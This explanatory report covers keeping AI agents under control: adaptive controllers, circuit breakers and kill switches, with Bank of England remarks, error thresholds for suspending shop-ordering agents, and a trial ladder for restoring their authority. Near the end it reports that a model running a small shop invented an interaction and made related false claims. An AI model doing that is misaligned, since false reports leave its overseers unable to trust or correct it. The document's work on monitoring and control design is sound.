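The adaptive mix produces 2.8 percentage points less growth a year than the AI alone if the AI is perfect, and 8.1 points more if it is fragile. If those were the only two possibilities, the mix would produce higher average growth whenever the chance of a fragile AI was above about 26%. It also limits the worst losses. With a fragile AI, the largest fall from a peak averaged 35% for the AI alone and 12.5% for the mix.

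The historical replay is less encouraging. When the AI's output was reliable, adaptive control cut the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 1.56 to 0.39. When the output was unreliable, it raised the ratio only from 0.83 to 0.99. In the test where the evidence improved, the controller raised the AI's weight from 0.26 to 0.76 as intended, but the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon notes that this test altered the quality of the evidence artificially and did not measure the AI's predictive skill directly.

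### Suspending authority by a rule set in advance

Both controllers need a running estimate of the agent's reliability, which may be unavailable in a crisis, but a circuit breaker needs only a threshold. In financial markets, a circuit breaker halts trading automatically once prices move more than a set amount, so nobody has to decide during a crash whose judgement to trust. A firm can build the same kind of stop into its own software.

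The Bank of England is considering how such rules might apply to AI. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), one of the Bank's deputy governors, looked at the effects of AI agents on markets and payments. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes her warning that agents that respond alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". It reports that the Bank is exploring whether markets need further safeguards, including market-wide circuit breakers or "kill switches" that could halt trading if faulty AI systems threatened financial stability.

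In September, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026). In November he told Politico that AI must remain under human control and that legislators should set its limits. He compared it to raising children, who need both opportunities to do things and some boundaries (Sabah, *BoE'den yapay zeka uyarısı*, 2026). These remarks support having a way to stop AI agents, but they don't settle what should trigger a stop or who should decide when to restart the agents.

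#### What a circuit breaker catches

Breeden's concern about agents that react alike is similar to the problem a chain faces when it runs one model in every shop. Suppose 100 shops have unbiased agents whose errors are unrelated and each have a variance of 4. The typical error in the chain's total order is then 20 crates. Head office decides to suspend all the agents whenever the total is wrong by more than 60 crates.

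If the errors follow a bell curve, the total is wrong by more than 60 crates by chance about once in 370 days. If a shared failure raises the typical total error to about 450 crates, as in the earlier example of correlated errors, the total passes that limit on 89% of days, and head office will probably suspend the agents on the first day. But if only one shop's agent fails, and its error variance rises from 4 to 40, the total passes the limit on only about one day in 250. A chain-wide rule would almost never catch that failure, so each agent also needs its own limit.

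Lowering the threshold would catch more failures but also cause more false alarms that stop the agents. At a threshold of 40 crates, a false alarm would occur about once every 22 days. Each handover costs 20 per shop, so frequent false alarms could cost more than the failures the lower threshold prevents. An automatic rule is still faster than a switch that a person must operate.

A trader can usually wait for the market to reopen, but shops still need deliveries. The chain's rule would therefore have to pass control elsewhere, for example to the reference formula or to a manager who has kept up with the orders.

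A circuit breaker or a more elaborate controller can react only to errors that are recorded. In a speech at the University of Zurich, Bailey asked for "better incident reporting, monitoring and follow up" and more testing of models before and after release (LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*).

### Giving authority back

A rule for suspending an agent needs a matching rule for restoring it. TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, by an executive at the finance software company Basware, proposes moving agents up or down between levels of autonomy, one process at a time. At the lowest level agents make recommendations, at the next they act within agreed thresholds, and at the highest they work independently. The advice comes from a company that sells such software, and the article gives no figures on how well the approach works.

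The ladder does let head office keep evaluating an agent after reducing its authority. If head office switches the agent off, the agent produces no new record, so there is little to base a later decision on. If the agent moves down to making recommendations, head office can compare each proposal with what the shop turned out to need. Dixon's controller can do the same, because it keeps receiving the AI's recommendations even when their weight is zero.

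A short trial can reveal a lot about whether an agent has recovered. Suppose an unbiased agent's error variance is either back to 4 or still 40, and head office restores the agent if its average squared error in the trial is below 13. An agent that hasn't recovered has a 10% chance of passing after five days of proposals and a 2.5% chance after ten. An agent that has recovered will nearly always pass either trial, so the longer one mainly delays its return. Each extra day costs the chain 6.4, the difference between the manager's cost and a reliable agent's, so the five extra days cost 32.

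These odds are reliable only if the trial days resemble the days that follow. It also helps to know why the agent failed. Yan and colleagues describe Anthropic's month-long trial of a model that ran a small shop. The model invented an interaction and then made related false claims. People corrected it, and it eventually recovered, but nobody explained what caused the episode or why it ended. A run of good days after such a recovery is weak evidence that the problem won't come back.
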